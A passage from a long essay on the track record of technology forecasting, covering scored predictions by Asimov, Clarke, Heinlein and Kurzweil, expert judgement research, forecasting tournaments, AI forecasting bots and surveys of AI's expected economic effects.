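If Arb's difficulty ratings measured difficulty, hit rates should fall as the ratings rise. Heinlein's do, but Asimov and Clarke did better on their difficult predictions than on their predictions overall. The numbers are small, so this could be chance. Predictions may also earn a 4 for being detailed, and writers go into detail on subjects they know. Hindsight is also a problem because the scorers knew what had happened. The document-reading phone looks fairly obvious to anyone who owns one, and a scorer who rates it a 3 for that reason removes a hit from the difficult group.

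Some of the right and wrong marks are also debatable. In 1986 Clarke's book predicted that by 2019 the descendants of factory robots would be working as crime fighters and "cybernetic companions", among other jobs. Arb marked the crime fighters right, citing a robot that Dallas police used in 2016 to kill a suspect with a bomb. It marked the companions wrong, citing Sony's robot dog. It is hard to see what standard would justify both marks.

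Clarke had also written that surgeons would one day operate "a world away from their patients" and that every hospital would be able to call on the best specialists. Arb marked this wrong because remote surgery is rare. Yet in 2001, four years after the deadline Arb had assigned, surgeons in New York removed the gall bladder of a patient in Strasbourg. Clarke's prediction about capability therefore came true late, but he was plainly wrong about adoption.

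Arb published its data and paid readers for corrections. One reader pointed out that Arb had given Heinlein credit for predicting that a giant electronic brain would control all aircraft, apparently because aeroplanes have autopilots. Arb changed the mark to ambiguous, though the reader thought the prediction was a complete miss.

In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model extract and mark the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov, which gives a rough check on how far two scorers agree. The model matched ten of Arb's predictions and gave seven of them the same mark. Two truly independent scorers might agree less often, because Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the marks closer to Arb's. Ten predictions are too few to give a precise rate of agreement, but the disagreement is a reason not to make much of the gap between a writer at 44% and a writer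 at 47%.

### Devices and what people do with them

All three writers were better at predicting what technology could do than how it would affect the economy or culture. Together, 110 of their 216 technology predictions came true (51%), against 61 of 173 about the economy or culture (35%). This is about the best numerical evidence that devices are easier to foresee than their social effects, but it is rough. Clarke's prediction that thousands of programmers would have to retrain is about jobs, but Arb filed it under technology. Arb also excluded every prediction unrelated to technology, so the figures don't cover what the three expected of, say, marriage or religion.

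Asimov's 1964 article shows the difficulty of predicting what people will adopt. Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* (2014) credits him with predicting video calls and household robots, and with a fair estimate of world population (6.5 billion, against an actual 7.1 billion). It also lists things that were feasible in 2014 but that people had not taken up. Asimov thought glowing wall panels would make windows old-fashioned, but people still liked looking outside. Airports have moving pavements, but city centres do not. He expected a worldwide campaign for birth control, and underestimated the opposition to it. He also feared that automation would leave most people without work and suffering from a "disease of boredom".

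Asimov judged capability well, and these errors are mostly about adoption and social effect. The magazine scored him leniently, though, crediting him with foreseeing the widespread use of nuclear power. He had written that nuclear plants would supply well over half of humanity's power by 2014, but that year they produced about a tenth of the world's electricity.

### The many marks of Ray Kurzweil

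The inventor Ray Kurzweil holds that computing and many other technologies improve exponentially, and that the improvement itself speeds up. He has made more predictions with specific dates than almost anyone. He also has a stake in their reputation. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Singularity University, which he founded with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training in exponential technologies.

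Kurzweil counted 127 of his 147 predictions as correct. The researcher Stuart Armstrong was unhappy with the ratings he found online, so he recruited volunteers to mark 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) reports the marks of these nine volunteers and of a separate group from Youtopia, a website where volunteers earned points. In 2020 a larger group marked 105 statements about 2019 from the same book. Dan Luu, a software engineer, made the harshest assessment in 2022, using a list of Kurzweil's predictions on Wikipedia.

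| Scorer | Predictions | Marked right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147, mostly for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true |
| Youtopia volunteers | the same 172 | 30% true or weakly true |
| 34 volunteers in 2020 | 105 for 2019 | about 24% true or weakly true |
| Luu | 59 for dates up to 2019 | 7% |

The scores differ partly because the predictions cover different time spans. Kurzweil did much worse over twenty years than over ten, and Luu's list mixes the two. But Armstrong's two groups scored the same statements and still differed by 12 points, and most of the remaining gap between 42% and 7% comes from the scoring rules. Luu gave no credit for "weakly true" predictions. He also required every part of a prediction to hold, so "personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books" failed because people in 2009 used only book-sized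 ones.

Armstrong's method split sentences into parts and scored each one separately, so a forecaster could earn credit for predicting that something would stay the same. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true.

The result also depends on how the marks are averaged. In the 2020 exercise, 12% of all the individual marks were "true", but when Luu averaged the marks for each prediction, only 3 of the 105 predictions came out as "true". Neither figure supports the 86%. The 12% is a fair estimate of how often a typical scorer would say "true". Luu called it meaningless, partly because volunteers had skipped questions, but only four of the 34 left gaps among the questions they attempted, and excluding them changed nothing. Luu's 3% is a much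 stricter measure, since a prediction that four in five scorers call true and one calls false averages out as only "weakly true".

Kurzweil's record for 2019 complicates the finding that devices are easier to predict than society. The five statements that every scorer marked false were all about virtual reality, including convincing touch and three-dimensional phone calls. His two best-scoring predictions were that the human underclass would still be an issue and that privacy would still be a major political and social issue. The privacy prediction, which included a database entry for nearly every move a person makes, was far from obvious in 1999. But in both cases he predicted that a social problem would persist, as Heinlein did when he correctly predicted no end to war. Social continuity may be easier to predict than social change, in which case scoring both under "society" would hide the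 difference.

Scoring predictions at a fixed date also treats those that come true a few years late the same as the flying cars, which matters for generative AI. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 computers would be making their own art and music in every field, and that people would be starting to have deep relationships with automated personalities. Luu reasonably marked the prediction about art wrong for 2019, but within about four years both predictions described ordinary products. Similarly, Clarke's 1986 book predicted that programmers would need retraining and said that engineers were working on "computers that program computers". Arb marked the prediction wrong for 2019, a few years before the coding agents that Cotra tested came on the market. These marks are fair, because the delay would have mattered a great deal to someone choosing a career in 2005, but a forecast that is ten years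 early can still be useful if it gets the direction right.

### Futurists and people in the trade

Luu scored Kurzweil's predictions as part of a larger project to learn which prediction methods work. He began with Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid choosing people whose results he already knew. Several of them, including Alvin Toffler, who wrote *Future Shock*, made predictions that were mostly too vague to score. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% in the part of his 1997 book *Visions* that Luu scored, although Kaku had interviewed more than 150 scientists for it. Patrick Dixon, a business writer, got 10% for *Futurewise* (1998), the best result of the group.

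Dixon saw correctly that telephone lines were getting cheaper, but wrongly concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005. He also expected mobile phones to spread quickly, but did not consider how they would affect demand for home lines.

Luu then looked for people who had done better. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who worked at Amazon and Google, made nine scorable predictions about his industry in 2004, and Luu gave him credit for four and a half. Luu was even more impressed by internal Microsoft memos from the early to mid-1990s, in which Bill Gates and Nathan Myhrvold predicted where computing was going. The company's leaders expected the web browser to become a platform that might matter more than Windows. The memos give few dates, so Luu could not score them as a percentage, but he thought their general picture was very accurate. He concluded that good predictors know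 their subject in depth and study their own mistakes, while futurists apply one or two big ideas to subjects they know only from conversation.

This is plausible, but Luu's evidence for it is weak. He says he chose the accurate group from memory, and people remember engineers who turned out to be right. Microsoft also employed Steve Ballmer, who had excellent information and said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would gain significant market share. Yegge was mostly predicting five to ten years ahead, which is easier than twenty. His score is based on nine predictions, so marking one differently would change it by 11 points. The insiders were also predicting their own industry, so Luu's comparison does not test whether they could foresee its products' effects on schools or elections.

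Kaku's result suggests that technical training outside the relevant field is not enough. He argued that physicists were especially good at predicting the future, but he put too much faith in technologies he regarded as "quantum". Chip engineers could have told him more about the future of chips.

### Why Luu and Karnofsky disagree

Karnofsky looked at predictions by Asimov, Clarke, Heinlein and Kurzweil and thought that futurists had done "fine", while Luu looked at much of the same evidence and thought they had done badly. They disagree partly because Karnofsky leaves out the predictions Arb rated ambiguous, whereas Luu would count a near miss as a miss. If every ambiguous case counted as a miss, Asimov's score would fall from 44% to 35%, Clarke's from 47% to 40% and Heinlein's from 32% to 28%. Luu would also throw out some of the hits as too vague to score. For example, Arb gave full marks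 to a statement that people "may well" use computers to foster creativity, which could hardly have turned out false. Luu still accepts that the three novelists did better than the futurists on his own list.

Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about how much credit boldness deserves. Karnofsky thinks it is impressive to get nearly half of a set of detailed, surprising predictions right, and he is inclined to be kind to Kurzweil because Kurzweil takes risks. Luu replies that boldness earns credit only if the correct predictions were bold too. Kurzweil's correct predictions included the continued growth of the world economy and the wider use of cochlear implants, which were already spreading. A sufficiently careful forecaster can even have a perfect record, as the economist Bryan Caplan does. He has won 23 public bets out of 23, largely by betting against people who had made wild claims. Luu is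 right, so a hit rate is of very little use without some measure of how difficult the predictions were.

The deeper reason Karnofsky and Luu disagree is that they want the answer for different purposes. Karnofsky argues that people should take forecasts of transformative AI seriously, which only requires that the forecasts have a fair chance of being right. He adds that the novelists were guessing casually, while modern forecasters survey experts, write long reports and train themselves to state probabilities. Luu wants to know whose predictions to rely on, which is a much stricter test. He doubts that probabilities help when the main input is itself a guess. His example is a model of AI timelines used by Open Philanthropy, in which the chance of transformative AI by the end of the century ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes.

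Karnofsky's evidence supports his modest claim that long-range prediction is not hopeless. It gives much less support to the idea that today's AI forecasts are better than Asimov's, because nobody can yet score the newer forecasts over fifty years. Selection may also inflate the three novelists' scores. Asimov often appeared on television to talk about the future, and a writer whose predictions soon looked silly might never have joined the Big Three.

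### Kahn and Wiener's confidence

None of these writers gave probabilities, so scorers cannot tell whether they were overconfident. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener came closer in *The Year 2000* (1967), which lists a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Kahn was a nuclear strategist who had co-founded the Hudson Institute, a research organisation. The book became a founding text of professional futurism.

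In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts rate technology forecasts from *The Year 2000* on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), and he counted an average of 2 or lower as accurate. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports that about 45% met that standard. The experts gave their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to the home and many uses of lasers, and their worst to those of human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence.

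Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each item a responsible person could argue "a great likelihood" of success by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser considers and rejects a charitable reading in which "great likelihood" might mean as little as 65%. The book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, on which Kahn and Wiener would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. At the top of that range, odds of five to one in favour are a probability of 83%, so the items on the main list should have been likelier than that.

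If they had put 90% on every item and 45 came true, their Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81 = 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% each time. Even at 65% they would have scored 0.29. Muehlhauser grants that the book as a whole claims to explore possibilities rather than predict, but this list reads like prediction.

A 45% hit rate is not bad, given how strange some of the items were. As Muehlhauser points out, judging it properly would require a 1967 poll of experts on the same hundred items, and none exists. Albright's breakdown by field is more useful. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. He attributed this to the long, steady fall in the cost of computing, which fits Soete's view that some technologies follow a more predictable path than others. However, nearly all of the items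 describe inventions or their use, so Kahn and Wiener's success with computers does not show that they foresaw how computers would affect society.

### Who foresaw the telephone

*Forecasting the Telephone* (1983), by the MIT political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, compared predictions about the telephone's effects, made between its invention and 1940, with what happened. Some of the best forecasts came from the people building the business. In 1878 Alexander Graham Bell told investors to expect cables that would connect houses, shops and factories through a central office, and eventually connect distant cities. Theodore Vail, who managed the Bell company, planned for a national network. The company founded AT&T in 1885 with a charter that provided for lines reaching the rest of the known world.

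Technical knowledge alone did not produce good forecasts. William Preece, a leading engineer at the British Post Office, told a parliamentary committee in 1879 that Britain needed the telephone less than America did because it had plenty of messenger boys. Pool attributed the better forecasts to combining an understanding of the technology with a sense of what customers would pay for. Preece also considered the market, but he assumed the supply of cheap messengers would not change.

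Bell and Vail could also make their forecasts come true. A plan that a company has the money and patents to carry out is partly a reflexive forecast, and so were the Microsoft memos. Bell and Vail's success therefore can't show how well an outsider with the same knowledge would have done. They also succeeded more in predicting the network than its consequences. Pool found that the telephone often pushed society in opposite directions at once. It made downtown skyscrapers practical, since offices on the fortieth floor could not have relied on messengers, but it also helped people and firms move to the suburbs. A forecaster could have predicted the telephone's spread perfectly and still not known whether cities would become denser.

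### Predicting the arrival of AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI, made from the 1950s onwards and gathered by researchers at the Singularity Institute. They could extract a date for the arrival of a machine with roughly human mental abilities from 95 of them. The experts disagreed widely, and their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or those in earlier predictions that had already failed. The most common forecast in both groups was that AI lay 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, and found no evidence for it.

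They had expected experts to be poor at predicting the first human-level machine. People become good judges when they can make many similar judgements and quickly learn which were wrong, but forecasters had no earlier human-level machines to practise on. Building AI systems would not give them that feedback either.

No such machine existed in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could compare the groups' dates with each other but could not tell whose remaining dates were more accurate. The standard answer in 2012 would have been a year between 2027 and 2037, which could still prove right. Their study also looked only at when AI would arrive. A computer scientist with no special insight into that date might still judge well what the next model will be able to do.

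Forecasters can make their predictions easier to score by attaching dates to them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks did this in a set of predictions published on 1 January 2018, which he meant to temper what he saw as irrational exuberance about technologies such as self-driving trucks and settlements on Mars. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* (2020), he repeats his promise to review them every New Year's Day for 32 years. The annual reviews make failures hard to forget, but Brooks, like Kurzweil, scores his own predictions.

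## Forecasting tournaments: whether experts predict better than others

Brooks's scorecard cannot show whether a roboticist predicts better than other people, because nobody else answered the same questions. Forecasting tournaments allow that comparison. Everyone answers the same questions before a deadline, and the organisers score the answers once the outcomes are known. Psychologists and sociologists had already studied when experts deserve trust, and their work gives some idea of how well an AI engineer might be expected to predict.

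### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent much of their careers on opposite sides of an argument about expert judgement. Klein studied fire commanders, who could often recognise that a house was about to collapse without working through the alternatives. Kahneman had started out assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt sure he could tell who would do well, but figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

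Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), agreed that intuition is trustworthy under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the person must have learned those signs through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander meets both conditions. A share trader does not meet the first, because any public sign that a price will rise should already have raised it. Confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgement is sound, because people feel confident when their evidence is consistent, even if they have very little of it.

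An engineer who predicts whether the next model will pass a coding test is fairly well placed, having seen many models, gotten results soon after each one finished training, and had a fairly steady trend to follow. Predicting whether law firms will hire fewer juniors in 2032 is much more like Kahneman's old job. The engineer might make a forecast like that a few times in a career, wait years for each answer, and still not know whether a recession caused the result.

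Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal among professionals. It also encourages overconfidence, since people who are often right about one thing can easily feel qualified to judge related matters. Klein found engineers less prone to this than most, because they usually decline to answer questions outside their field. But he was describing people such as structural engineers, who face direct consequences when they are wrong, while an AI engineer faces hardly any for being wrong about lawyers' jobs.

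These conditions apply to hunches, so an engineer who looks up hiring records and starts from a base rate could do better. Simple formulas often beat human judgement when the evidence is weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas were more accurate than professionals in 63 and less accurate in 8. The formulas were often wrong, but they treated weak evidence consistently, which people find hard to do.

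### Building a technology and knowing where it will be used

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002), sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish "contributory expertise", which is enough knowledge to do the work of a field, from "interactional expertise", which is enough to discuss the work usefully with people who do it. Collins spent years among physicists who were searching for gravitational waves. According to American Scientist, he could discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, although he could not perform the experiments or work through the mathematics.

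One of Collins and Evans's main cases is a dispute in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster contaminated the hills. The local sheep farmers knew how their sheep behaved and where the rainwater went, but government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Collins and Evans consider the farmers experts without certificates. The farmers did not need to learn radiation science for their knowledge to be useful, because only one side had to understand the other, and the scientists could have made the effort. Collins and Evans also argue that scientists have no special authority on technical questions outside their own specialism.

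The lawyers are in the position of the sheep farmers. An engineer has contributory expertise in building models, while partners and trainees know how a firm divides up its work and what its clients will accept. A good forecast needs both kinds of knowledge, so either the engineer must learn enough about law firms to question the lawyers properly, or a lawyer must learn enough about AI to question the engineer. Experience can also carry over between related fields, which Collins and Evans call "referred expertise". Someone who has introduced drafting software at several banks probably knows something useful about introducing it at a law firm, but someone who has only trained models does not.

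Collins and Evans, though, were asking who should contribute to technical decisions, not who predicts accurately. Lawyers know their firms as they are now, but they have had no more practice than the engineer at predicting how AI will affect those firms. Together, the two theories suggest that AI experts should have some advantage in forecasting capability, and that nobody should have much advantage in forecasting social effects.

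### Tetlock's political experts

Philip Tetlock, who later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, began testing political experts in the 1980s. He asked 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for future events, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. As Kahneman and Klein summarise it, the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers.

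That summary understates how useful general education was. Tetlock's specialists clearly beat a group of undergraduates, although they did about as well outside their own subjects as within them. Simple rules that extrapolated from the recent past did better than most experts. Tetlock also found that experts who drew on many ideas were more accurate than those who explained everything with one big idea, which is close to what Luu concluded about futurists.

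Kahneman and Klein inferred that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. They ask readers to imagine how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Their conclusion is stronger than Tetlock's evidence supports. He showed that these experts' knowledge did not help them predict, but not that nothing could. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters later did consistently well, at least over short periods.

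The project is poor evidence that generalists beat specialists, though people often cite it as proof. They do so because its forecasters reportedly did 30% better than intelligence analysts who had access to secret information. That figure came from a leak to a newspaper columnist, and much of the underlying data is still secret. The analysts may also have been working outside their specialities. For example, an expert on the Horn of Africa could have been forecasting the price of the rouble.

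### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a better comparison, which ran from June to October 2022. Over four stages, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other threats to humanity, explained their reasons and tried to persuade each other.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, compared with 1% for the median superforecaster. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion did not change either group's forecasts much, even though the organisers rewarded good arguments.

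The experts were not a random sample. About 42% had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Analysts had classed people as experts by their publications and work history, so an AI expert in this tournament did not necessarily build AI systems.

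By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results. The first three are scores on standard tests for language models, and the ratios show how much more likely the experts had thought each result was.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
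|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. This fits the expectation that experts forecast capabilities better, but there are only four results, and they are not really independent. Rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four, so a person who expected it would have done well on the whole set.

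The experts may also simply have expected more from technology in general. They did worse than the superforecasters on two climate technologies because they overestimated progress. Their median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the actual cost was $7.50. General optimism about technology would have made forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for these climate technologies, regardless of the forecaster's knowledge of either field.

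### How the scoring rule affects the result

How much worse the superforecasters did on the Olympiad question depends on the scoring rule. Since the event happened, the Brier scores are:

- Domain experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84
- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95

By this measure, both groups did very badly, and the difference between them is small because 8.6% and 2.3% both score close to 1, the worst possible score.

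The logarithmic score, another common measure, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Lower is again better, and forecasters again do best on average by stating what they really believe:

- Domain experts: −ln(0.086) ≈ 2.45
- Superforecasters: −ln(0.023) ≈ 3.77

The superforecasters' score is now more than 50% higher than the experts'. The logarithmic score rises without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero, so calling something almost impossible rather than unlikely can make a big difference to a forecaster's score.

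Which scoring rule is better depends on the purpose. Suppose an insurer had sold a policy that paid £1 million if AI reached gold level, and had set the price by multiplying the probability by the payout. Using the experts' forecast, it would have charged £86,000 and lost £914,000. Using the superforecasters', it would have charged £23,000 and lost £977,000. These losses are nearly the same, as are the Brier scores. But if a customer had spent a fixed £1,000 on cover, the insurer would have owed about £11,600 at the experts' price and £43,500 at the superforecasters'. An insurer selling cover this way should care about the logarithmic score.

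### Equal overall, and no better than a simple rule

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Expertise of some sort mattered, because a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

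Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. If a tournament asks about twenty possible upheavals and one of them happens, a forecaster who gave each a 2% chance gets an average Brier score of about 0.05, while one who gave each a 20% chance gets 0.07. Lower is better, so the first forecaster wins, and also wins on the logarithmic score, because the 2% forecasts were closer for the nineteen upheavals that did not happen. But an average score counts every question equally, and if the one upheaval that happened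 matters more than all the others combined, people might have prepared better by listening to the second forecaster.

The institute also checked whether the most accurate short-run forecasters held particular views about long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so neither people who are very worried about AI nor people who are relaxed about it can claim the better forecasting record. But thirty-eight questions may be too few to identify the best forecasters, and the next large batch will not have answers until 2030.

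The long-range numbers themselves are also open to doubt. In a separate survey of the public, the institute found that estimates of extinction risk fell by six orders of magnitude when it asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. One of the institute's employees, replying to a reader, guessed that experts and superforecasters are probably less sensitive to the wording.

### Social scientists forecasting society

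Almost none of this evidence tests forecasts of social effects. The resolved questions covered subjects such as weapons, energy and AI test scores, which are much closer to capability than to what happens in a school or a law firm. The best test of forecasts about social change came from a project led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, who invited social scientists to predict the kinds of trend they study.

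Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, chose twelve measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarisation, support for each main party, and racial and gender bias. In May 2020, they gave 86 teams just over three years of monthly data and asked them to forecast each of the next twelve months. A second tournament that autumn had 120 teams, more recent data and a six-month horizon. The researchers also collected forecasts from 802 members of the public for the first tournament.

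The social scientists were significantly more accurate than the public on only four of the twelve measures. Grossmann and colleagues also compared them with three mechanical methods: the historical average, a straight-line trend, and a random walk, which starts from the latest figure and adds typical past changes. The scientists beat all three methods on only one measure in the first tournament and on five in the second. Political scientists have written a great deal about polarisation, but in the second tournament the straight-line trend predicted it more accurately than the social scientists did.

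Grossmann and colleagues measured error against the typical month-to-month change in the earlier data. In the first tournament, the scientists' average error ranged from about one times that change on the easiest measure to nearly six times on the hardest. This is a harsh standard, because the earlier data came from before the COVID-19 pandemic and the forecasts covered its first year. Many teams seem to have stayed close to the latest figures just before those figures shifted. Their errors were larger in the first six months than in the following six, when some trends moved back towards normal.

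That makes the study more relevant to generative AI, which could also disrupt steady trends. The mechanical methods used only the same figures, whereas the scientists could also consider how lockdowns might affect people's happiness or politics. In most cases, this gave the scientists no measurable advantage. Newer data did help. Among teams that entered both tournaments, autumn forecasts had about a fifth less error than spring forecasts for the same six months.

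Expertise still had some value. Teams did better if a member had published research on the subject or had taken part in earlier forecasting competitions, but each explained only about 1% of the variation in accuracy. Teams that used past data were more accurate than the half or so that relied only on theory or intuition, and simple statistical models beat complicated ones. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy, as Kahneman and Klein would have expected.

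The results make it hard to argue that AI companies could get reliable forecasts of social effects just by replacing their engineers with social scientists. Social science may still be useful for understanding society. A sociologist might explain very well why polarisation rose without being able to predict its level next March.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now compete in forecasting tournaments. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a general language model with extra software that guides it through research. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced a regularly updated set of questions to measure the accuracy of such systems. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. As recently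 as mid-2025, the models scored better than the site's ordinary users but clearly worse than its top forecasters.

That gap has almost closed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on regular contests between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. On Metaculus's scale, where zero is a tie, the professionals led by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026, and 0.26 that summer. If the teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 would appear about 94% of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so the average bot is much weaker than the best.

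The Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, had similar results. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes led the summer competition, followed by two humans and two more bots. AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September, and AFP reported that no AI had won it before. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, so he has a reason to praise them, but a year earlier he wrote that they could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions.

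These systems have never run a laboratory or worked in a law firm, so their success suggests that much of the skill in answering tournament questions comes from reading widely and weighing the evidence consistently. Consistency was also why formulas did well in the studies that Kahneman and Klein cite. Human expertise is still necessary because the systems learn from what experts have written. Some of what experts know, such as a lawyer's knowledge of how partners really decide whom to hire, may not be written down anywhere.

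AI forecasters may also help settle whether Kahneman and Klein were right to blame the environment for experts' failures. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top* describes two possibilities for the next year or two. If human forecasters are already near the limit of what is predictable, AI systems will level off at or slightly above human accuracy. If AI systems become far more accurate than people, the limit was human ability. Either result would be informative about forecasting events a few months away, but much less so about forecasting the 2040s.

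### What tournaments leave out

A forecasting tournament needs questions whose answers the organiser can check. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), such clear-cut questions do not represent the messiness of real situations. An organiser can ask how many junior lawyers the largest firms will hire in 2032 and check the answer in employment records. It is much harder to check whether juniors still learn good judgement, though this may matter more to their clients. The organiser could count complaints against lawyers instead, but these might rise simply because AI makes them easier to write.

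Slow effects create a different problem. If a change in legal training takes fifteen years to affect the quality of senior lawyers, a forecaster could get feedback on only two or three rounds of such questions in a career, which is far too little practice to satisfy Kahneman and Klein. Just before the 2022 tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit existential risk badly because accuracy feedback is slow and good short-term substitutes are hard to find.

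One possible substitute is to score people on how well they predict other participants' forecasts, which the organisers can check immediately. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. But the method mainly tests whether someone knows what others think. Someone in 1963 who knew exactly what the telephone industry thought of lasers would have scored well without expecting fibre optics.

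Tournaments also cannot score predictions about an effect that nobody thought to ask about. Participants in the 2022 tournament made their last updates on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within weeks of the release, teachers were arguing about students using it to write their essays. Foreseeing this would not have improved a participant's score on any of the 38 resolved questions, because none of them was about schools.

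## Surveys of experts on the social and economic effects of AI

Nobody can yet score forecasts of how AI will affect jobs and incomes by 2050, but surveys can record what different groups expect. Avin complained that surveys show what experts believe but not why. Researchers can partly address this by asking for conditional forecasts, which separate a person's beliefs about AI from their beliefs about the economy.

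In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy research, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Between October 2025 and February 2026, participants forecast growth, work and inequality in the United States for 2030 and 2050. They gave their overall forecasts, as well as what they would expect if AI progress up to 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

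The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, not how many people use it. In the slow scenario, AI can review research as well as a capable doctoral student, do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, outperforms all paralegals and customer service agents, and can write a Pulitzer-worthy book and negotiate its contract.

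The sample is less distinguished than the phrase "leading economists" in the project's publicity suggests. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and 147 (about 3%) finished the survey. Of the economists, only two came from the list of well-known names, which included every Nobel laureate in the subject, and 37% had published in one of the top five journals. They were also younger and more often European than the people invited. Reweighting the answers for experience and continent made little difference, but it can't correct for any differences between people who are willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI and people who aren't.

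### What the groups expect

On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The table shows each group's median forecasts for 2050, first overall and then if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Group | Annual growth: overall | Annual growth: rapid | Participation: overall | Participation: rapid | Wealth of richest 10%: overall | Wealth of richest 10%: rapid |
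|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
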